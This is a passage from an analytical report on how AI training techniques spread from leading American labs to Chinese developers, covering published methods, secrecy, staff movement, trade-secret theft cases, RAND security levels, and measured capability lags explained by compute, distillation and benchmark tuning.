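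Nvidia has since added Muon to its training software and tested it on the design of Kimi K2 with 256 of its newest chips. Each chip did 1,029 trillion useful training operations per second with Muon, about 2% fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW. PyTorch also includes Muon, and users can switch from Jordan's way of scaling the updates to Moonshot's by changing one setting.

American developers can gain from techniques that Chinese companies publish, and they have more chips to run them on. Rhodium Group predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would use DeepSeek's methods to build larger models rather than to spend less on compute. If a technique works better at scale, as mixture-of-experts layers seem to, American developers could gain more from it than its inventor.

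### What weights and papers leave out

Open weights reveal a model's architecture, because nobody could run the model without knowing it. A rival can see how many layers and experts the model has, how it selects experts and what it stores about earlier text. Moonlight used V3's architecture, so it could run from the start on software that already supported V3.

A model's weights reveal much less about its training than about its architecture. They contain no record of the training text or its order, or of the problems and rewards used in reinforcement learning. Someone with only Moonlight's weights could copy its architecture but would have no instructions for training it with Muon. Moonshot chose to publish those instructions in its paper, and also released its software and copies of the model from several stages of training.

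According to Buck, developers who release open weights still keep secret how they mix their training data. He doesn't think this secrecy matters much to outsiders trying to make AI safe. It may matter far more to a rival, since Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains most of the recent gains in efficiency. If so, architecture, the component that spreads most easily, is not the most valuable one.

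Failed experiments are also mostly missing from papers. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. A company that copies V3 avoids some of those costs, but it doesn't know which alternatives DeepSeek rejected, so it may test them again when it changes the design. Moonshot's account of why the original Muon failed at scale is valuable partly because companies rarely explain their failures.

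### Whether developers are publishing less

Google published the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts layer, but OpenAI withheld most details of GPT-4 and o1. Leading developers had also kept earlier findings secret. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla rule before DeepMind published it in 2022. Outsiders learned the rule because DeepMind also found it and chose to publish, not through a leak from the other two companies.

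Leading developers now release models sooner after training them. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck thinks competition has since made developers unwilling to wait that long. Rivals therefore learn what is possible and can start distilling sooner, but a release doesn't show them how the developer trained the model. Companies also increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which make it harder to work out what the underlying model is doing. Buck expects the leading company to become more secretive if AI speeds up AI research, because a company with a safe lead would have less reason to release its best models.

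Meta has moved away from openness as well. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, Epoch AI had reported that Meta had discussed dropping its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one. Meta's next generation of models would reportedly be closed at first, with open versions to follow "eventually".

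Chinese developers differ in how much they disclose. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason, but may have reversed this decision with ERNIE 5.0. Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories in general seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary, but it is an interested party and gives little support for the claim. Alibaba's practice is consistent with this, but Moonshot and Zhipu have continued to disclose important parts of how they train their models.

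If Chinese companies closed their best models, techniques would spread more slowly among them as well as to the United States. Moonlight combined an architecture from DeepSeek with an optimiser from Jordan's group, and Zhipu adopted the same optimiser. Without such exchanges, each company would have to use more of its scarce compute to repeat experiments that another had already done. Chinese developers would then take longer, on average, to adopt new techniques, even if the American leaders became no more secretive.

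### Techniques that stayed secret

The table omits any techniques that never spread. As far as outsiders can tell, five of the six it lists were public by the time a large model used them. Only reasoning was withheld, and its history is known because OpenAI released a product that depended on it and DeepSeek then published a working method. Rivals would get no such signal from a technique that improved a model by a fifth without changing how it behaves.

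Studies of adoption have the same gap. Cottier and colleagues could count only published innovations in documented models, so their totals leave out methods that companies kept secret. A similar count in 2021 would have missed the Chinchilla rule, which was then useful to the few people who knew it. Buck doesn't say when OpenAI or Anthropic learned the rule, so nobody can calculate from his account how long they had it to themselves.

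He doubts that the leaders have many such secrets today, because open models trained with less compute and worse data aren't far behind closed ones. But he concedes that open developers probably rely heavily on distillation, which partly hides how far their methods lag. The leaders can also misjudge what their rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its reasoning method.

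The dated histories cover only techniques that spread, so they would omit any that stayed secret. If 40% of the leader's yearly gain never reached a trailing developer and the rest arrived after four months, the histories would show a lag of four months, even though the developer fell further behind every year.

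## What staff moves, theft cases and expert judgement show

Techniques that a leading laboratory never publishes can still reach its rivals when people change jobs, talk to friends or, occasionally, steal files. DeepSeek employs many researchers who once studied or worked in the United States, but few appear to have come from the companies with the most valuable secrets. In the most prominent theft case, a Google engineer took files about computing infrastructure, not training methods. Career records and court cases don't reveal leaks that nobody noticed, so estimates of how much leaks rest largely on expert judgement.

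### What people know that papers leave out

Papers leave out most failed experiments and many details of the training data, but their authors remember both. They also know which promising results in small models disappeared in large ones. This knowledge is especially useful to a developer short of chips, since each failed experiment uses a larger share of its compute.

As an example of a valuable negative result, Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, many-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A rival that hired one of them could have spent its compute on something else.

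How much a departing employee can take with them depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, that some techniques fit into a few sentences of conversation, while others are training systems with tens of thousands of lines of code. An employee can remember a trick for tuning a model, but would need files or former colleagues to reproduce a whole training system. Data falls in between, because a person can remember the rules for filtering and mixing text but not the text itself.

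### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records authors' institutional affiliations. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, published their update, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

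| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (about 30%) |

The update used a stricter rule for including authors, so the rise from 24% to 30% does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek hired more people with US experience.

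Of the 49 researchers in the first study, 31 spent a single year in the United States and only nine spent five years or more. Nineteen started in China, went abroad and returned to China, which was the most common path. Another 11 began in the United States and ended up in China, while seven moved from China to the United States and stayed. In the 2026 update, about 70% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China.

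Zegart and Johnston call this a one-way transfer of knowledge and conclude that the United States is failing to keep the researchers it trains, but their sample can't show how many it keeps. Everyone in it wrote papers for a Chinese company, so we would expect most of those who had been to America to have gone back. The sample leaves out the many Chinese researchers who stayed and joined American companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, studies of leading AI papers have found that authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI research as authors from the United States do.

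What the researchers could have learned in America depends on where they worked. The 2025 study lists 65 US institutions, mostly universities, with some hospitals and companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google appears once, as a researcher's current affiliation, which suggests that the researcher moved from DeepSeek to Google and not the reverse. Zhenda Xie, one of the 31 people who contributed to all five papers, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the scientific society Optica. Daya Guo, another of the 31, has past affiliations with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York and Microsoft Research in Britain. Universities publish most of their research, so researchers who spend time at one learn how to do good work but learn few of the leading companies' secrets.

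Some of the employers listed in these records are odd for AI researchers, including the drug company Pfizer, a children's hospital and a maker of fuel cells. OpenAlex has probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name, which would exaggerate how many have been to America. But the records would also miss anyone who worked at a closed laboratory without publishing, so the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic is only weak evidence that DeepSeek hired nobody from them.

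The studies are more informative about how well DeepSeek can work things out for itself. In 2025 the median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, meaning seven papers with at least seven citations each. The median contributor to OpenAI's o1 report had an h-index of 6, though merged profiles may inflate DeepSeek's figure. Researchers with this much experience may need only an outline of a method to reconstruct it. More than half of the DeepSeek authors have never held a post outside China, but those with US experience are the most cited, so American training probably still helps.

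People also leave DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) reports ten departures, based on the list of nearly 300 research and engineering authors in the company's April 2026 V4 report. Any who joined other Chinese companies could take DeepSeek's unpublished knowledge with them. Such moves would shorten the lag between Chinese developers without bringing them new techniques from the American leaders.

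### The theft of Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he copied confidential documents to a personal account. The government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, refers to more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets.

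While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage. The judge found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports. The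 Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions restored, and Ding has appealed his theft convictions.

The stolen files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This information would help a company use more of the computing power it already has. It would not shorten the diffusion lag in the gap formula, because it doesn't include methods for getting a more capable model from the same number of operations. A delivery of chips that made a laboratory's cluster five times larger would gain it seven months, but poor engineering could reduce that to four. Files like Google's could help the laboratory recover some of the difference. The benefit would be smaller for a company with Nvidia or Huawei chips, because it would have to adapt anything designed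 for Google's chips.

It is unclear whether any Chinese developer benefited. The Justice Department's account of the trial describes Ding's plans and his pitches to investors, but mentions no supercomputer or model that resulted from them.

In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the start-up programme that gave Zhisuan seed money) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of trade secrets. This is a government accusation, not a court finding. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

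An FBI official had called the January verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, so the August ruling left the government without its main precedent. Ordinary theft of trade secrets is easier to prosecute because it doesn't require proof of a link to a foreign government. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before he left the company. He had consulted them in his next job, at a start-up based in China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. The department did not present this as an AI case. The two convictions show that engineers have taken American secrets to Chinese start-ups, but neither involved a method of training models or one of China's leading AI developers.

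### Why techniques are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep a model's weights, which are a large file, on a few guarded servers, but a training technique exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a technique is and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the Transformer, for example, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Some techniques also become partly visible in a finished product, as o1's reasoning did.

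Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. A rival that learned this method before it was published could have made each of its later models more useful.

The rival would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, so getting more chips would make a stolen technique more valuable.

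RAND consulted twenty specialists in AI research, AI safety, and hardware and software security about how techniques might leak. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. They judged which routes to a company's secrets would be feasible for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attack and defence to find where its draft security levels were too weak or too strict. The final report lists 44 routes and five security levels, each level designed to stop attackers up to a certain strength.

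| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | One capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Industry best practice |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Classified information, a programme to detect insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers |
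| 4 | 100 specialists with state resources, a year and $10 million | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists with state resources, several years and $1 billion | Stricter separation of people and information, probably with government help |

The first two levels impose little burden, and RAND thinks most leading developers may already meet much of what these levels require. The top two would change how researchers work, because a company can't keep techniques secret without restricting who talks to whom.

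The experts rated routes that depend on people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including an amateur with a $1,000 budget. Employees talk about their work at conferences and social events, former employees remember what they worked on, and staff make ordinary mistakes with passwords and settings. These leaks depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill, so a small Chinese start-up could learn something useful without help from an intelligence agency.

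These ratings describe what the experts consider possible, not how often it happens. They also give little indication of how complete the leaked information would be. An overheard remark that a certain approach works might save a rival months of doubt, as the release of o1 probably did for DeepSeek, but the rival would still have to work out the details.

### Two estimates of how long secrets last

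In mid-2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak to the Chinese government the key breakthroughs needed for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He meant reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other methods that could sustain progress once developers ran out of text to train on. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that the companies did almost no background checks.

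Aschenbrenner thought these secrets could be worth as much to China as ten to a hundred times more compute. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so a factor of ten is roughly two years of progress and a factor of a hundred is roughly four. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and two-year-old methods would therefore face a hundredfold gap, and compute would account for only half of it on a log scale. He roughly estimated that export controls made compute three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, and he considered it inconsistent to enforce them while letting equally valuable techniques leak.

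Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in mid-2026. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning, one of the methods he had in mind, to train R1 well before then, but there is no public evidence that a leak helped. OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach worked, and other teams have rebuilt unpublished systems from an outline without inside help. Part of what he feared did happen, though perhaps not in the way he expected. Other breakthroughs may have leaked without outsiders finding out, so nobody can say with confidence whether his forecast was right.

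He did not think leaks were inevitable. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, few enough for the company to vet and monitor closely. This is more optimistic than RAND's view that many techniques have to be shared widely among engineers to be used. Both could be true, since a few people can keep a discovery secret while they study it, but a company has to tell many more to build it into its products.

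Strict security would also slow the laboratories that adopted it. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would be better off with research at 90% of its current speed than with research that rivals could copy at once. The gap formula supports this argument. If the leader's annual progress slowed by a tenth on a log scale, a rival's diffusion lag would need to grow only from six months to about six months and three weeks to keep the gap in methods as wide as before. But each company would bear the burden of its own security while the whole country shared the benefit, so companies may do less than the national interest requires.

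In May 2026 Buck estimated the value of inside information. He guessed that a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing what he would know as an outsider 2.5 months later. The company employees he asked gave similar answers, but he is not very sure of the number and would like someone to do a proper survey.

If the 2.5 months were a diffusion lag and efficiency tripled each year, a lagging laboratory's methods would be only about 1.3 times less efficient than the leader's. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would then face a total gap of less than thirteenfold. Compute would account for 91% of that gap, so more chips could close most of it.

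But Buck was asking how useful the information would be for making AI safe, and he considers algorithms and architecture the least important inside knowledge for that. An optimiser that halved the cost of training would hardly matter to him, but it would matter a great deal to DeepSeek. He also knows more than most outsiders because he regularly talks to employees of the leading companies, some of whom have told him what seemed to be important commercial secrets. An engineer in China probably hears less of this gossip. A trailing developer also has to make a technique work in its own models, while Buck only has to understand it.

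For these reasons, the diffusion lag for training methods is probably longer than 2.5 months. Twenty months after OpenAI released o1, Buck still wished he knew more about how the leading companies train their reasoning models, which also suggests a longer lag.

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner's factor of ten or more is what the secrets would be worth if American companies kept them for years. Buck's 2.5 months is an estimate of how far ahead insiders are now, while people in the industry share secrets in conversation. Buck has heard such leaks himself, so his account also supports the RAND experts' view that conversation is an important way for secrets to spread.

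### Theft that nobody detects

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes that China has completely penetrated every leading American laboratory and downloads their research every night. He gives no evidence, but the small number of prosecutions does not show that he is wrong. Prosecutors indicted Ding 22 months after he began copying files, and he spent much of that time promoting his company to investors. A careful hacker abroad might never be caught, and a secret passed on in conversation leaves no copied files for investigators to find. Convictions therefore show only the minimum amount of theft.

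The dates when Chinese companies adopted techniques offer a partial check on Andreessen's claim. If DeepSeek had received all of OpenAI's research on reasoning from November 2023 on, it could have had a reasoning model well before late 2024, when the first sign of one appeared. The delay makes it less likely that Chinese companies were getting everything and using it quickly. It doesn't rule out theft, because an intelligence agency might not share what it steals with private companies, and a company might ignore a stolen idea until a rival's product proved its value.

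Undetected theft would not change the diffusion lags that researchers calculate from such dates, because a lag is counted the same way whether the follower read a paper, worked the method out or stole it. Theft would, however, change forecasts of future lags. If DeepSeek relied on stolen information, better security at American companies would make its next lag longer, but it would make little difference if DeepSeek worked from public hints.

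Comparisons of released models have a similar weakness, because a developer that trains with stolen methods looks as efficient as one that invented them. A high compute multiplier for Alibaba or 01.AI therefore isn't evidence of where its methods came from. Histories of who invented which technique can also be wrong, because a company could present a stolen one as its own.

Theft makes it hardest to estimate how much a restricted developer would gain from more chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has stolen a technique that makes no difference at its present scale but triples efficiency in training runs five times larger. Its current models would not reveal the technique, so outsiders would think its methods were further behind than they are. With five times as many chips, its effective compute would grow fifteenfold instead of fivefold, and it would make up twelve months of its lag instead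 of seven. A published technique could have the same effect, but outsiders would know it existed and could allow for it.

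## Measured capability lags and developers' own accounts

Researchers can measure a capability lag from test scores without knowing how any technique reached the trailing developer. Recent measurements put the best Chinese models between four and ten months behind the best American ones, depending mainly on the tests. Most of these lags are surprisingly short, because by the gap formula a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about ten months behind even if it knows every technique the leader knows. Either Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than the leaders, or something makes them appear to.

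### How researchers count the months

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and measures the lag as the time since the best American model was last no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months, with a minimum of four. The maximum was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

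A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. The same laboratories can look four months behind just after a release and eight months behind just before the next one, so an average over a long period is more informative than a single comparison.

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a similar comparison of open-weight and closed models, covering January to May of that year. This is nearly a comparison of China and the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. The open models were four months behind on average, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

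The four-month estimate depends on a lenient rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

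The difference in scores suggests a slightly longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Six or seven months is a better summary of these data than four.

### Government tests and private tests

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports the six-month figure. CAISI ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on its own servers and found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier, matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

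Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a fairly short lag in cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to put the lag between open and closed models at four to eight months for AI capabilities in general.

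GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, did not reduce the lag further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity performance of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* appears to describe this finding as a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Barry measured only cybersecurity, so the result doesn't establish how far GLM-5.3 trails in general ability.

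Even within cybersecurity, the gap depends on how hard the test is. In Zhipu's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a harder test, which requires attacks on well-defended software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An easy test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once their scores are nearly the same. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one fixed set of benchmarks to track the gap over several years.

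Percentages can mislead in the same way. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, the lowest on record. Converting 6% into months requires knowing how fast scores on those tests rise. The gap also varies by task. GLM-5.2 scored 13 points against Claude Opus 4.8's 26 on long programming tasks, but 81 against 85 on tasks in a command-line terminal.

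Measured lags are longest on tests whose questions are kept secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. His analysis predates GLM-5.2.

By late November 2026 the lag may have been growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on an index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of that difference comes from tests the firm had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to about nine.

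### The gap that compute doesn't explain

A measured lag and a compute ratio together give an estimate of how efficient the trailing developer's methods are. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the worked examples above, a lag of m months equals a gap in effective compute of 15^(m/12). Dividing that gap by the compute ratio, R, leaves the part that compute doesn't explain:

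trailing developer's disadvantage in methods = 15^(m/12) / R

A seven-month lag equals a gap of about 4.9. Dividing that by a compute ratio of 10 gives a disadvantage of 0.49. A figure below 1 is an advantage, so the trailing developer appears to get about twice as much from each operation as the leader does. Taken literally, this would mean that it is using methods the leader won't have for another eight months.

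The table gives the trailing developer's apparent efficiency relative to the leader's, for several lags and compute ratios.

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Gap in effective compute | Efficiency if R = 5 | If R = 10 | If R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, open models, lenient rule | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 6 months | CAISI, GLM-5.2 overall | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 7 months | Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
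| 10 months | Ihle, upper end for private tests | 9.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

This method attributes to efficiency whatever the compute ratio doesn't explain, including errors in the lag, the ratio and the assumed growth rate. An error in the growth rate alone could explain the discrepancy. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, a seven-month lag would equal a 9.8-fold gap, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about as efficient as the leader.

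### Comparing single training runs

The ratio of 10 applies better to yearly budgets than to training runs. If Chinese developers put a larger share of their compute into the final run, the ratio between runs would be smaller, and that alone might explain why they look efficient.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough test, because they include both the ECI score and the estimated training compute of some models. Fourteen points on the index correspond to about a year of frontier progress, or a fifteenfold increase in effective compute, so a difference in scores can be converted into a ratio of effective compute. GPT-5, for example, scored 5 points more than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is equivalent to 2.6 times as much effective compute. But GPT-5 used about 16 times as much physical compute, so Moonshot appears to have got six times as much from each operation as OpenAI.

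| American model | Chinese model | Ratio of training compute | Chinese score minus American score | Apparent efficiency of the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | 4.4 | −4.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 16 | −5.0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated version (May 2025) | 8 | +0.1 | 8 |
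| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 1.0 | +5.6 | 3 |

The Chinese model looks more efficient in every pair, so a smaller ratio between training runs can't fully explain the puzzle. It does help explain the case of Qwen3-Max, since GPT-5's training run seems to have been less than five times as large.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Two of the Chinese models came out three months after the American model in the same row, which would account for a factor of 1.3 if progress is threefold per year. The figures also depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2 Thinking would look about 75 times as efficient as xAI's Grok 4, which probably used far more compute than it needed.

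The last pair is the most informative because the two models used almost the same compute and came out within two weeks of each other. Both are open, so outsiders know more about their size. But OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it gave away, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap slightly.

### Chips that nobody counted

Chinese developers might have more compute than outsiders think. If the true compute ratio were about 5 instead of 10, a seven-month lag would require no advantage in methods.

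Hidden chips are a poor explanation for the results of individual training runs. When a developer publishes a model's weights and states how much text the model was trained on, anyone can estimate the training compute without counting chips. The estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 is the same whether the chips were bought, rented or smuggled. DeepSeek would have had to misstate the amount of text to hide a larger run.

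Developers could still have used uncounted chips for experiments, which can't be detected from the finished model. They could also have used them to generate synthetic training data or run a long stage of reinforcement learning, and developers rarely disclose how much compute those take. Uncounted chips may therefore explain part of how Chinese developers found efficient recipes, but probably not how little compute the recipes needed. The national estimates that already include rented and smuggled chips also tend to put the ratio well above 5.

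### Distillation

If distillation saves a factor of three, in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, the developer that appeared twice as efficient as the leader has methods that are about 1.5 times less efficient, or about four months behind. This is why Buck warns that the capability gap understates how far open models' algorithms lag. Developers can obtain enough data for distillation. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are accurate. Several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Losing a threefold saving would add almost five months to a developer's lag with no change in its own methods, so the curbs on distillation that Tom's Hardware describes could widen the lag even if techniques spread as fast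 as before.

### Tuning models to the tests

Training a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark can raise its score more than its general ability. The difference between Ihle's public and private results suggests that Chinese developers do more of this than American ones. He thinks they may be "teaching to the test" unintentionally.

Zhipu has a financial reason to care about public rankings. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Zhipu's position in those rankings directly affects its share price. The post adds that Zhipu probably cares only slightly more about them than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

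CAISI's results partly support this. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a secret test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language.

| Software test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
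| PortBench (secret) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 is only six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but 36 points behind on the secret one, PortBench, which could mean it was tuned to the public test. The comparison with Opus 4.8 shows no sign of tuning, since Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Odds are a fairer comparison than percentages because each point is harder to gain near the top of a scale. GLM-5.2 may also do badly on PortBench because it is weak at large programming jobs, as its score on other long tasks suggests.

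Private tests probably measure capability more accurately than public ones, because developers can't prepare for the exact questions. With a lag of eight to ten months and a compute ratio of 10, the trailing developer's apparent efficiency falls to between about 1 and 1.6 times the leader's. Tuning to public tests could therefore explain most of the trailing developer's apparent efficiency advantage, even without distillation.

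### Unreleased models and real inventions

All these lags start from the release of an American model, but Epoch AI says the leading companies don't always release their best models. If a company had a model for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of seven months would really be nine. A nine-month lag equals a 7.6-fold gap and reduces the trailing developer's apparent advantage from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would make the real lag shorter.

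Chinese developers have also made advances, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's version of Muon, and Mint reports that Western researchers have adopted some of DeepSeek's published techniques. But to stay twice as efficient for years, Chinese developers would have to keep inventing faster than American developers copied them, or American developers would have to waste compute because they have plenty. Some waste is likely, judging by Grok 4, but it is hard to believe every leading company would ignore a free way to halve its training costs.

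Distillation and tuning together seem enough to explain the Chinese models' apparent efficiency. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, and tuning hides three months of lag, equivalent to another factor of two, these models would look six times as efficient as they are. That would account for every pair in the table except the one with the updated R1, which comes close after adjusting for the three months between the two releases.

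The same assumptions give an estimate of the diffusion lag. A nine-month capability lag, the middle of Ihle's range for private tests, corresponds to a 7.6-fold gap. With a compute ratio of 10 and a threefold saving from distillation, the trailing developer's methods would be 2.3 times less efficient than the leader's, or about nine months old. The seven-month average capability lag from public tests gives a diffusion lag of four months. A diffusion lag of four to nine months agrees reasonably well with the timeline of reasoning models, but the estimate is sensitive to the compute ratio. With a ratio of 20, the longer lag would fall to less than two months, and the shorter one would become a lead, with the trailing developer's methods more efficient than the leader's.

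### Liang Wenfeng in 2024

Executives at Chinese laboratories know their own compute and methods, which outsiders have to estimate. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave the most specific account in July 2024, before his company released V3 or R1. In The China Academy's translation, *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), he estimated that the best Chinese models needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. He said that weaker model structure and training doubled the requirement, and that learning half as much from their data doubled it again.

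At a threefold annual rate of progress, a fourfold disadvantage corresponds to using methods about 15 months old. If the compute ratio was 10, the total gap would have been fortyfold and the capability lag about 16 months. Two months before the interview, the lag on Epoch AI's index had reached 14 months, so Liang's estimate fits the measurements well, although the compute ratio at the time is uncertain.

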